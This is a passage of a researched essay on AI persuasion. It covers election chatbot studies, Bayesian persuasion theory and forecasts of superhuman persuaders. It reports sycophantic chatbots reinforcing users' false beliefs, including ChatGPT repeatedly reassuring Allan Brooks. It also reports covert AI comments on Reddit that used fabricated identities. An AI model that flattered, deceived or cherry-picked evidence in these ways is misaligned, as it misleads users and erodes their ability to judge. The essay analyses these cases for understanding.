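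The quiet chatbot in the third row is a tenth as persuasive as the campaign's chatbot, but it gains more votes because it reaches 25 times as many people. A campaign that reaches 1% of voters could gain at most 50,000 votes, even if its chatbot permanently persuaded everyone it reached.

Chen and colleagues made a similar calculation with real data. They ran advertisements on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people reached, 102 sent the chatbot at least one message and 73 (0.9%) sent at least two. If the same share of 130 million American adults took part, there would be about 1.1 million conversations. In the researchers' survey experiment, a chatbot raised support for cheaper college tuition for immigrants by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later. With the 5-point effect, 1.1 million conversations would yield about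 57,000 votes nationwide.

This test has since become a standard example of how few people want to discuss politics with an AI. *Science* used it in an August 2026 feature, according to Huxiu's Chinese summary, *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026). The summary says about 8,000 people saw the offer and 73 had a conversation of at least two rounds. However, many of the 8,253 may have scrolled past the offer without reading it, so they didn't necessarily consider a conversation and refuse. The 0.9% measures how many people an online advertisement can bring to a chatbot, which a campaign needs to know, but not how many would discuss politics with a chatbot they already use.

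The same study's estimate that chatbots persuade voters more cheaply than advertising also depends heavily on an assumption. Chen and colleagues assumed that in real life a chatbot would keep all of the effect it had in their experiment, but a video advertisement would keep only 1%. That was the lowest guess among the 12 experts they surveyed, and the median was 14%. Using the median, the cost of winning a vote by advertising would fall from $100 to about $7, far below the $48 to $74 for a chatbot.

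*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) concludes that getting people's attention is harder than being persuasive. The field experiment partly supports this. Its chatbot already had people's attention but could not direct much of it to basic income without changing the subject.

### Could small effects still matter?

In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly 6 million. Any of the imaginary campaigns in the table would have decided a contest that close. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. But so could a rainstorm or a badly designed ballot paper, and campaigns rarely know in advance which contest will be so close. If both sides use similar chatbots, some of their effects will cancel out. A company that slanted a widely used chatbot would worry people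 more, because the opposing side could not answer it within the same conversation.

Chatbots can reach a growing number of people. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots in June 2026, up from a third in 2024, and about a quarter used them daily. In a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, described in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15% planned to get political information from chatbots. Many others may read AI-written answers at the top of their search results without choosing to use a chatbot.

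Chatbots can also influence beliefs through the news people get from them. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), based on an international survey, found that 10% of people used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. In the youngest group, 17% did. Only 1% of people called AI their main source of news, so most users also get news elsewhere and may see opposing views there.

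People who were very interested in news were the most likely to use chatbots for it, and people on the far left and far right were more likely than average to do so. Such people tend to have firmer opinions, which would limit the effect of a biased answer. But 44% of users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. If chatbots spread to people who care less about politics, more users would have views that are easy to change.

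### What happened in real campaigns?

Campaigns used AI widely in the 2026 midterm elections, mostly to make advertisements. They spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, according to figures Tadepalli collected, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending. Fewer campaigns used chatbots to text with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported on Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia who described himself as "pretty against AI" but used the chatbots to help voters feel heard. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) found that companies were training bots to sound like the candidates and to record what each voter cared about. People in the political texting business disagreed about whether this would transform campaigns or only add to the texts that voters already found annoying.

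Tadepalli cites one political campaign in which 1.7% of the people it texted responded to the chatbot, and 10–20% of those kept talking for an hour or more. That is 17 to 34 long conversations for every 10,000 people texted. An hour is much longer than the conversations in most experiments, so the few who stayed may have been unusually open to persuasion or have already agreed with the candidate.

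Tadepalli also argues that if AI messages had changed many votes, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is reasonable evidence against a very large effect, but it can't rule out a small one, because polls miss for many reasons and a four-point error could easily hide an AI effect of half a point. Also, most of the money paid for advertisements that people watched, so the result is only weak evidence about conversations.

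Foreign governments have used chatbots to write propaganda since at least 2024. OpenAI's first report on the subject rated five such operations on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. None scored above 2, which means none had reached a substantial real audience. However, the report covers only early cases that OpenAI had caught, and these operations mostly posted messages instead of holding conversations.

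### Grok and the Reddit experiment

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects, from baseball to sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt. The episode shows that one such change can alter what a chatbot tells very many people within hours. Nobody measured users' beliefs before and after, so it is not evidence that the claims convinced anyone. Users noticed almost at once, which fits the field experiment's lesson that a chatbot cannot raise a subject very often without users noticing.

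Researchers from the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum OpenAI had used in its own tests. They posted AI-written comments from anonymous accounts without telling the forum's users or moderators. According to Linch, the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing people's minds. OpenAI's graders had placed GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile.

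The AI also used false identities, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned plans to publish the study after a public outcry.

Linch thinks the deception makes the experiment more realistic, since someone using AI to manipulate people would lie too. But it also makes the ranking harder to interpret, because the false identities may explain some of the persuasion. A comment about sexual violence from a supposed rape victim has an authority that an honest chatbot lacks. The researchers measured persuasion by the public marks that the forum's users award to comments that change their view, instead of by private ratings, and did not follow up to find out whether the changes lasted. Most importantly, these users had asked strangers to argue with them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that covert AI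 persuasion can work outside a laboratory on people who want a debate, but only weak evidence of how it affects other people.

### When a chatbot agrees with a false belief

In all these cases, someone other than the user chose the belief that the AI promoted. The most extreme changes reported in everyday use have started with the user's own idea, which the chatbot then encouraged over days or weeks. Some of these users developed delusions, which are false beliefs that a person maintains despite overwhelming evidence. Journalists often call this "AI psychosis", though it is not a medical diagnosis.

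The usual explanation is sycophancy, language models' tendency to agree with users and flatter them. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people often like to be told they are right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that raters sometimes preferred a well-written reply that agreed with them to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable.

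Repeated agreement from a chatbot can make people confident in an idea they first thought unlikely. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that he has found a way to break modern encryption. He assumes that the chatbot is an honest judge, four times as likely to praise the idea if it is right as if it is wrong. On that assumption, he should multiply the odds by four each time the chatbot praises the idea. His confidence rises to 31% after the first round of praise, 64% after the second and 88% after the third. This reasoning is sound, but if the chatbot would have praised any idea, he started from a false assumption. Its praise was then no evidence, and he should still put the chance at 10%.

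The conversation can also make further agreement more likely. As the man becomes more confident, he describes the idea as a discovery instead of a question. The chatbot responds to that description and to its own earlier praise, which is still in the text it works from. He may start to see friends who doubt the idea as uninformed and consult them less.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of this process in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their simulated users updated their beliefs perfectly rationally, and some still became confident in something false. Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts did not eliminate the risk, because it could still select true facts that favoured the user's idea. Neither did warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic. The simulations show that people need not be irrational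 or ill to spiral in this way. They can't show how often it happens, because they leave out sleep, boredom and conversations with other people, which can interrupt the process in real life.

### A documented case and an allegation

One of the best-documented cases is Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness. Hill and Freedman (2025) examined the transcript of his conversations for the *New York Times* article *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral*. Brooks began with a question about the number pi. Over three weeks and about 300 hours, ChatGPT encouraged him to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break encryption. He asked it more than 50 times whether the idea was real, and it reassured him. He began to abandon the belief after he asked another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which said the discovery was very unlikely to be real.

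The transcript shows what ChatGPT wrote and how Brooks responded. He later sued OpenAI, but the transcript alone is not enough to determine whether the company is legally responsible for what happened to him.

Other accounts rely more heavily on allegations. In December 2025, the estate of a Connecticut woman sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had reinforced her son's paranoid beliefs before he killed her and himself. The son had earlier psychiatric problems, so even if the chatbot did reinforce his beliefs, it may have worsened an illness he already had.

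### How common is it?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 560,000 people. This figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT made ill. Schizophrenia alone affects about one person in 300, so many people with psychosis would use such a popular chatbot even if it had no effect on them.

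*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It estimated that about one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a far-fetched theory. The researchers measured what could mislead people, but did not follow users to find out what they believed afterwards. Their estimate is also not comparable with OpenAI's, which counted people rather than conversations.

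To show that a chatbot caused a delusion, researchers would need to know what would have happened without it. Mania can make people sleep little and talk for hours, so a long conversation with a chatbot may be a symptom as well as a cause. No ethical experiment could randomly assign people to a chatbot that encourages delusions. Researchers could instead compare similar people before and after a model became less sycophantic, or follow new users over time. There is good evidence that chatbots have reinforced false beliefs, and a plausible mechanism by which they could start new ones, but there is not yet a reliable estimate of how many of the people affected would have stayed well if they hadn't used a chatbot.

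These cases suggest that chatbots can shift beliefs more than short experiments have measured. Brooks spent more than 1,000 times as long with ChatGPT as participants typically spent in the British contests, and he came to believe something he would probably have found absurd at the start. But a chatbot that agrees with everyone pushes people towards different beliefs, such as that they have made a mathematical breakthrough or that their neighbours are conspiring. Someone who wanted to use it to spread a particular belief would first have to get people interested in that belief.

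## Does theory set a limit on how far anyone can be persuaded?

Experiments measure how far particular AI systems moved particular people. Economists have asked how far any persuader could move a listener who reasons in a given way. They have found a strict limit for listeners who update their beliefs correctly and know how the persuader decides what to reveal. Listeners who misjudge the persuader's method lose much of that protection, and some can be persuaded without limit.

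### How evidence should change a belief

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The change depends on how likely the claim seemed beforehand, which statisticians call the prior, and on how much more often the evidence would appear if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose you think there is a 25% chance that a colleague is off sick, which is odds of 1 to 3. You notice that her bicycle isn't in the rack. It is always missing when she is sick, and it is missing on half the days when she is well, because she sometimes takes the bus. A missing bicycle is therefore twice as likely if she is sick, so you double the odds to 2 to 3, which is a 40% chance.

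Firm beliefs take a lot of evidence to shift. Someone who gives a claim a 1% chance of being true should raise that only to about 9% after seeing evidence that is 10 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way, like praise from a chatbot that praises every idea, shouldn't change their estimate.

### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow asked whether anyone can benefit from persuading a perfectly rational listener who knows what the persuader is trying to do. Their example is a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty, and she convicts if the evidence raises that to at least 50%.

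The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full result, and the judge knows how the investigation works. The judge would acquit every defendant if there were no investigation, and would convict only the 30% who are guilty if the investigation were perfect.

The prosecutor can do better with a flawed test that always incriminates guilty defendants but also incriminates three in seven innocent defendants. The table shows what happens to 100 defendants.

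| Test result | Guilty | Innocent | Judge's belief in guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminates | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Clears | 0 | 40 | 0% |

The judge convicts all 60 people the test incriminates, even though she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get as many convictions as possible. She believes each of the 60 is 50% likely to be guilty, which makes convicting as good as acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she settles ties in the prosecutor's favour. If the test incriminated even one more innocent person, her belief would fall below 50% and she would acquit everybody.

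Her average belief, however, is still the 30% she started with, because her belief rises to 50% in 60 cases and falls to 0% in the other 40. Any test that she understands will also leave her average belief unchanged. If she knew in advance that the result would raise her belief on average, she should have raised it already.

This limits how often a persuader can succeed. If the judge reached 50% in more than 60 of the 100 cases, her average belief in guilt would be above 30% even if she were certain of innocence in all the others. In general, the chance of raising a belief to a given level can't exceed the starting belief divided by that level. So a persuader could raise someone's belief from 2% to 50% at most 4% of the time.

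The prosecutor still gains, because a conviction depends only on whether the judge's belief reaches 50%. When the test clears someone, her belief falls from 30% to 0%, but she would have acquitted that person anyway. A persuader trying to raise her average rating on a 0–100 scale, which is the goal in most AI experiments, would gain nothing.

The judge gains nothing either, because she makes the right decision in 70 cases (30 convictions and 40 acquittals) and would have been right in 70 by acquitting everybody. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) extends this problem to an AI persuader and a person who has to answer several yes-or-no questions. If the answers are independent, an AI that persuades as effectively as possible for its own ends leaves the person no more accurate than before. If the answers are related, the person can gain something, but only up to a fixed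 factor.

### Can a persuader mislead a rational listener?

The prosecutor's test misleads the judge about 30 innocent defendants, raising her belief in their guilt from 30% to 50%. But it also clears the other 40 completely, so her average belief in the guilt of innocent defendants falls from 30% to 21%. For guilty defendants, it rises from 30% to 50%. So on average, her beliefs move towards the truth in both groups.

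*Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* (Francetich and Kreps, 2014) proves that evidence does not, on average, move a Bayesian listener away from the truth if the listener knows how likely each piece of evidence is when the claim is true and when it is false. The evidence can still mislead the listener most of the time. In the paper's example, Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that a die is loaded to show more fives. If it is loaded, a throw still shows another number 80% of the time, which lowers her estimate to 9.6%. The other 20% of the time it shows a five, which raises her estimate to 11.8%. Her estimate after one throw therefore averages 10.06%, slightly closer to the truth than her original 10%.

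Their formula also limits how likely bad luck is to mislead someone. A person who starts by giving the truth a 50% chance has at most a 15% chance of ever giving it less than 1%, however much evidence they see.

The undecided people who heard an AI promote conspiracy theories did not behave like this ideal listener, because their belief in mostly false theories rose on average. They did not meet the proof's condition, because they learned only afterwards that the AI might have used false information.

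### When the listener misjudges the method

If the judge mistakes the prosecutor's test for a perfect one, she becomes certain of guilt in 60 of 100 cases and certain of innocence in the other 40. Her average belief in guilt therefore rises from 30% to 60%.

The number of convictions is the same as before, but her mistake would matter more in a stricter court. A judge who required a 90% chance of guilt and understood the test would convict nobody on its results, and no other test could make her convict more than a third of defendants. The mistaken judge would still convict 60 out of 100. There is no limit on how far a listener can be persuaded if she is wrong enough about the method. The prosecutor could even use a test that incriminated everyone, and the mistaken judge would be certain that every defendant was guilty.

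Over many trials she might become suspicious, because a perfect test should incriminate only about 30 defendants in 100. Someone who asks a chatbot about one unfamiliar subject has no such record to check.

A persuader's method is also hard to know outside simple examples. In *Bayesian persuasion*, Tadepalli applies the courtroom model to AI and expects that, in most real cases, nobody could even define the full set of possibilities the listener has to consider. A chatbot's user would need to know how often it would make a particular argument if the conclusion were false, which is harder to find out than the error rate of a blood test shown to a judge.

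### Selected evidence

Unlike Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who can't conceal a result, most persuaders can search for evidence, present what helps their case and leave out the rest.

Suppose a listener gives a claim a 50% chance and then hears ten true facts, each favouring it by 1.2 to 1. One such fact would raise the listener's belief only to about 55%. But if the listener takes all ten as a fair sample of independent evidence, the odds grow by a factor of 1.2 ten times, to about 6.2 to 1, or a belief of 86%.

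Now suppose the persuader chose the facts from a longer list, and each of the remaining facts either favoured the claim or counted against it by the same ratio of 1.2 to 1. The table shows what a listener who knew this should believe.

| How the persuader chose the ten facts | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|
| As a fair sample | 86% |
| Stopped after finding ten favourable facts among 20 | 63% |
| Stopped after finding ten favourable facts among 40 | About 50% |
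| Showed every favourable fact among 20 | 50% |

If the persuader shows ten facts and those are all the favourable ones among 20, the other ten must count against the claim, so they cancel the ten that the listener heard. If there are 40 facts to choose from, the persuader could almost always find ten favourable ones even if the claim were false, so hearing ten is hardly evidence for it.

A fact-checker would find nothing to correct in any of these cases. This helps explain how an AI told to be accurate could still raise belief in conspiracy theories. It also suggests that people need to be most careful on subjects with many facts, because a persuader has the most to choose from there.

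Real listeners seem to accept one-sided evidence less readily than this arithmetic allows. In the British contests, AI systems made about 37 claims per conversation. If each claim had favoured the AI's position by 1.2 to 1 and listeners had treated the claims as a fair sample, a belief of 50% would have risen to 99.9%. The actual change was about 13 points. The comparison is loose because support for a policy is not a probability, but people must either have discounted many of the claims or found that they added little to each other.

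### Counting the same evidence repeatedly

A listener can also go wrong by treating several reports of one fact as separate facts. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022) studied listeners who interpret any single message correctly but fail to see that messages may be connected. It proved that a persuader who can send these listeners unlimited messages can produce any belief in them, whatever the truth is.

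For example, suppose good products always pass a safety test and bad products pass it 99% of the time. One pass is very weak evidence and should raise a reader's belief that the product is good from 50% to just over 50%. But if the reader sees 300 reports of the same pass and counts each as a new test, their belief rises to 95%. The maker of a bad product could mislead the reader this way 99 times out of 100.

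Nobody would read 300 reports in one conversation, but 17 would be enough if the test were more informative and bad products passed it only 83% of the time. Someone who hears the same point from a chatbot, a website and a friend may count it three times, even if the website and the friend both got it from the chatbot.

Even poor reasoners can have some protection if they know the relevant data. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) considers a listener who can't tell correlation from causation. A recruiter can persuade this listener that joining a union raises wages just by pointing out that union members earn more. But if union members did not earn more, the recruiter could not persuade the listener, because the claim would contradict figures the listener can see.

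### New explanations for known facts

A persuader may be able to change someone's mind without adding any facts. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies persuaders who offer a new interpretation of facts the listener already knows. Suppose an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor who assumes the chance of success was the same each time would give a sixth company a 57% chance. The entrepreneur might argue that something changed after the failures, so only the last three companies count. An investor who accepts this argument would raise the estimate to 80%.

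In the model, listeners adopt whichever interpretation makes the known facts more likely. The investor assumes that nothing changed, which gives this exact sequence of failures and successes a 1.7% chance of happening. The entrepreneur says something did change, which raises the chance to 8.3%, so the investor accepts that interpretation even if it is false. Because events are partly random, a persuader who already knows what happened can invent an explanation that fits better than the truth.

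But an explanation that fits the facts well can't also move beliefs very far. You would not believe that one successful free throw shows a basketball player is the next LeBron James. Successful free throws are common and players like James are extremely rare, so that explanation fits the facts badly.

The bound follows from Bayes' rule. The new belief equals the starting belief, multiplied by the probability of the facts if the claim is true and divided by their overall probability. The first of these probabilities can't be more than 100%. The overall probability must be at least as high as it was under the listener's own interpretation, or the listener would reject the new one. So:

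*New belief ≤ starting belief ÷ probability of the facts under the listener's own interpretation*

Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate this with Pat, who is deciding whether to invest in a fund that had high returns last year. Before considering those returns, he thinks the fund has a 20% chance of being good, and he will invest only if that chance reaches 50%. He also believes that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones have high returns in a given year. These beliefs imply a 35% chance of high returns, and seeing them raises his estimate that the fund is good to 43%, so he doesn't invest.

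A broker might tell Pat that good funds always have high returns and bad funds never do. On that account, last year's high returns had only a 20% chance, compared with 35% on Pat's own view, so he rejects it. The broker does better by admitting that about 19% of bad funds have high returns too. Pat's belief that the fund is good then rises to 57% (20 divided by 35), which is the limit, and he invests. If Pat had believed that only 10% of funds were good, the limit would have been 33%, and no interpretation could have made him invest.

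Strong starting beliefs therefore protect people, but surprising facts weaken that protection. Suppose the fund's returns had been so high that they had only a 7% chance under Pat's own view. Dividing 20% by 7% gives more than 100%, so the bound no longer rules anything out, and the broker could convince Pat that the fund was certainly good.

The exact details of a long and complicated record are also improbable, which gives a persuader more freedom as long as the details are open to interpretation. This may be part of the appeal of conspiracy theories about events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, which left many odd details for a theory to explain. Facts with only one plausible interpretation reduce that freedom, and enough of them make persuasion impossible.

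In this model, adding a rival persuader does not reliably bring listeners closer to the truth. Persuaders compete to make the known facts look inevitable, and listeners have little reason to change their minds over facts that look inevitable. They may therefore end up close to their starting beliefs, whether or not those were right. In a debate between AI systems, by contrast, each side can introduce facts that the other left out.

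The model also implies that a persuader facing different kinds of people does better with private, tailored messages. It implies no particular size for the advantage, so the small benefit of personalisation in the British experiments is consistent with it.

The bound has two conditions. The persuader must not change or add to the facts, whereas a chatbot can add new ones, including false ones. The persuader must also be unable to change the listener's starting belief except by interpreting those facts. Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that without this second condition, a persuader could make a listener who was open to every interpretation believe anything.

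All these models assume that the persuader can find the best message. In practice, finding it takes work, and *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) considers how the computation needed to produce persuasive messages affects when and where people persuade each other. A language model that can draft dozens of explanations in a minute makes the search easier, so it would get closer to the limit for a given listener but could not exceed that limit.

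### How vigilant are people?

Real people reason imperfectly but aren't completely naive. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) argues that humans have evolved mental abilities for avoiding deception. Speakers often benefit from misleading their listeners. If listeners believed everything, they would be better off not listening, and communication would break down. People still rely on communication constantly, which suggests that they judge whom and what to believe fairly well.

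They compare this to walking down a busy street. We trust strangers not to bump into us, but we also watch where they are going, usually without noticing. In conversation, people similarly keep track of whether a speaker is competent and honest, and whether a claim fits what they already believe. When a trusted speaker contradicts a firm belief, the listener has to lose some confidence in either the speaker or the belief.

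Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the paper, has since gone further, arguing that people are too hard to influence. He says that most attempts at mass persuasion fail, from Nazi propaganda to campaign flyers, and that people reject valuable messages more often than they accept false ones. A chatbot that covertly tried to persuade people for eight weeks had only a tiny effect, which fits his view.

There is good evidence that people consider a speaker's motives when they know them. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) describes two online experiments with 626 and 555 people in the United States. In one scenario, a stranger, neighbour, close friend or romantic partner recommended a credit card and would receive a bonus of $0 to $1,000 if the participant signed up. People trusted the advice less as the bonus grew, especially when they thought the recommender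 was selfish. In the first experiment, their average answers closely matched a Bayesian model of how much to discount such advice, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 across three kinds of decision.

The situations were imaginary, and the researchers told people exactly what the speaker would gain. Schwartzstein and Sunderam cite other research in which people didn't allow enough for a persuader's incentives. A chatbot's users usually can't see its system prompt or know who benefits from its advice, so even vigilant users may see no reason to be suspicious.

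Checking the claims themselves is harder, and psychologists disagree about whether people do it automatically. In an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, people read invented definitions such as "A Monishna is a star" and then learned whether each was true or false. When they were distracted at that moment, they tended to remember false statements as true. Gilbert took this as evidence that people first believe what they read and reject it only afterwards. Sperber and colleagues object that nobody had any reason to care what a Monishna was. In later experiments with statements that mattered more, such as whether a man was a good father, people did not automatically believe them.

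But even an attentive listener can compare a claim with only a small part of what they know. Sperber and colleagues argue that people mostly check a claim against the beliefs that come to mind as they work out what the speaker means, because searching their whole memory would take too long. A false claim about an unfamiliar subject may contradict none of those beliefs. This would help explain why participants in the British contests hardly noticed whether an AI's claims were accurate.

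Arguments can also persuade listeners who distrust the speaker. Sperber and colleagues imagine that Andy doubts whether his friend Steve has a girlfriend. Barbara thinks he does, but instead of saying so, she mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot. Andy can then draw the conclusion himself without taking her word for it. When the premises are true, this lets people learn from someone they don't fully trust. But a chatbot that can invent plausible premises could use the same method to persuade people who would never accept its conclusion on trust.

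So vigilant people still respond to arguments, and the large effects of some AI conversations don't show that people are simply gullible. People may be responding to what look like good reasons, but they often can't tell whether those reasons are real.

### Refusing to be argued into things

People who know they can't evaluate an argument can also ignore it. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, describes reading books by Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radically different history of the ancient world. Velikovsky's case seemed obviously correct to him, but then so did the rebuttals, and then the replies to the rebuttals.

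Alexander escaped by reading other unconventional historians. Their theories seemed just as well supported but contradicted each other, so most of them had to be wrong. He concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history and decided to accept the views of professional archaeologists. If someone now offered him a brilliant argument against those views, he would agree that it made sense but refuse to change his mind.

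This policy follows from Bayes' rule, though it may sound closed-minded. If false arguments on a subject seem just as convincing to you as true ones, then finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it is true. The policy works against a persuader of any ability, because making an argument more convincing doesn't make it better evidence.

This policy also blocks true arguments. The AI that argued against conspiracy theories would have had no effect on believers who followed it. Which claims sound too strange to consider also depends on what someone already believes. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* points out that in some communities, the strange claim is that astrology doesn't work. In Alexander's view, people who follow arguments wherever they lead are more likely to become cranks or even terrorists, but they are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody believes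 is wrong.

The policy is also too strict for someone who has even a little ability to judge arguments. Suppose you find 90% of true arguments on a subject convincing, but also 60% of false ones. A convincing argument then favours its conclusion by 3 to 2 and should raise your belief from 50% to 60%, so ignoring it would discard evidence. You would still need to allow for the chance that the persuader tried many arguments and showed you the most convincing.

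Alexander applies the policy only to subjects that he knows little about and that are full of deceptive arguments. Others who do the same have to recognise which subjects those are. Many of the students who discussed reasoning puzzles with an AI were confident in wrong answers, so people may not know when they need the policy. Those who rely on experts instead are also vulnerable to a persuader who can impersonate the experts or discredit them.

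### Who is protected?

The courtroom result shows that a listener who reasons correctly and knows the persuader's method can't be convinced of just anything. The limit depends on the listener's starting belief, so greater intelligence would not help a persuader get past it. Someone who refuses to consider arguments on a subject can't be persuaded by them either, but also can't learn from them.

No such guarantee covers people who mistake selected evidence for a fair sample or count the same fact many times. In theory, a persuader with enough material could make them nearly certain of almost any claim they didn't already consider impossible. This may not hold in practice, because the mathematics assumes that they make the same mistake every time, keep listening and never discuss what they hear with anyone else.

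The same person can also be wary on one subject and trusting on another. Someone buying a used car knows that the seller will leave out its faults, and so discounts the sales pitch. The same person might ask a chatbot about a new tax and treat its ten best arguments as a fair summary. Whether theory sets a limit therefore depends less on the persuader's skill than on how well the listener understands where the evidence came from.

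## Could future systems convince anyone of anything?

The writers who worry most about future AI persuasion expect systems that surpass the best human persuaders, or that people trust so much that they rarely check what the systems tell them. They do not claim that an AI could convince anyone of anything. Elon Musk came closer to that claim in an October 2026 post that Tadepalli quotes. He wrote that "so many people are going to get one-shotted" (overcome in a single attempt) by super-persuasive superintelligences, and that he might be one of them.

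### What the forecasts predict

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, expected AI persuasion tools and people's defences against them to improve gradually. He doubted that the tools would improve massively, but thought even small improvements could make society worse at noticing and solving its problems. He gave a 5% chance that this would matter more than AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

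*Risks from AI persuasion* (Beth Barnes, 2021) described three kinds of persuasive AI, each of which would succeed with about half of its users. The table gives Barnes's estimates of the chance that each would become technically possible, with roughly $100 million of effort, at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans.

| Kind of AI | What it would achieve | Chance |
|---|---|---|
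| Highly competent persuader | People know it may lie and fake evidence, but after talking with it they trust it more than other sources for at least a few days | 15% |
| Companion | After some months, people feel a bond with it, and it influences their opinions as much as a fairly charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | People trust it more than their friends on questions they can't check, and let it filter much of their information | 30% |

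Barnes called these "very made-up numbers". The assistant now has the best experimental support, because two-thirds of the students who had learned that an AI was always right gave up a correct answer when it disagreed with them. Even the highly competent persuader would fail with half its audience. It would win the other half's trust rather than their agreement to any particular claim, although that trust would make them easier to mislead later.

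*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) makes the current case for concern. Linch expects that AI could soon be substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. This would not require irresistible arguments, or messages that hijack the brain the way malicious code hijacks a computer. Linch wrote most of the essay before November 2026, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on how fast AI research was accelerating at Anthropic. Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI can fully automate AI research.

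### Many persuaders in one system

A preacher, a salesman and a politician may each win over people whom the other two can't. An AI that had learned all their styles could choose the best one for each listener. Suppose ten persuaders each succeed with 20% of people, independently of one another. About 11% of people would resist all ten, so an AI that always chose the right style would persuade the other 89%.

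But if all ten succeed with the same 20% of people, combining their styles adds nothing. The political experiments suggest a lot of overlap, because personalisation helped the AI only slightly and skilled persuaders differed little from each other. Those experiments involved short text chats about policy, though. People who join a religion or a revolutionary movement may differ much more in whom they will follow.

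We may also overestimate what talent can achieve because we forget the many prophets who had as much conviction as the founders of religions but no followers. Some of the founders depended on a war or an economic collapse that made people ready to listen. An AI could make up for some of this by backing many causes or human leaders at once and concentrating on whichever gained ground. That would give it influence over events, but it still couldn't choose whom to convince or of what.

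### Learning from millions of conversations

Kokotajlo thinks persuasion could become much more effective because some strategies work only in exactly the right form, and no human has the time or data to find it. He imagines an AI that has learned from past conversations how to unsettle a certain kind of person with a philosophical question, then change the subject sympathetically. In this example, when the AI argues a week later for giving machines rights, it succeeds 50% of the time instead of 10%.

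The data may be affordable. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. That is more than 500 times as many as Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model. Their model barely improved the leading commercial systems, but they trained it on short conversations about politics, and much more data might reveal strategies it missed.

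It is hard to tell what worked. Barnes points out that asking people what they think straight after a conversation is unreliable, because the change may not last and people may not believe what they say. Asking months later is more reliable, but most of the effect has usually gone by then, and small effects are hard to compare.

Suppose people's ratings vary with a standard deviation of 20 points for reasons unrelated to the persuader. Researchers would need about 250 people per strategy to have an 80% chance of detecting that one strategy beats another by 5 points. If the lasting difference is only 1 point, they would need about 6,300 per strategy. An AI that had to test thousands of strategies this way would learn slowly and expensively.

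Companies can get faster feedback from what their users do. A shop can see within minutes whether a customer bought something after talking to its chatbot, and the maker of a companion app can see whether people come back. Training on this feedback could make an AI much better at selling or keeping people's attention, but it might not help the AI persuade them to change religion. Developers could also have a model practise on AI systems that imitate people, but it might learn tricks that work only on the imitations.

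### Months instead of minutes

Barnes thinks the main limit on persuasion today is the time persuaders can spend with each person. Political campaigns have small effects, but they usually get only minutes of someone's attention. Friends and partners probably have much more influence, and an AI companion could spend as much time with someone as a friend or partner does, at little cost.

A companion also wouldn't need to change anyone's mind permanently. Barnes notes that it only has to bring people back before the effect wears off. In the British experiments, most of the AI's effect faded within ten months, but participants had talked with it only once. If someone talked with the same AI every evening, the effect might never have time to fade.

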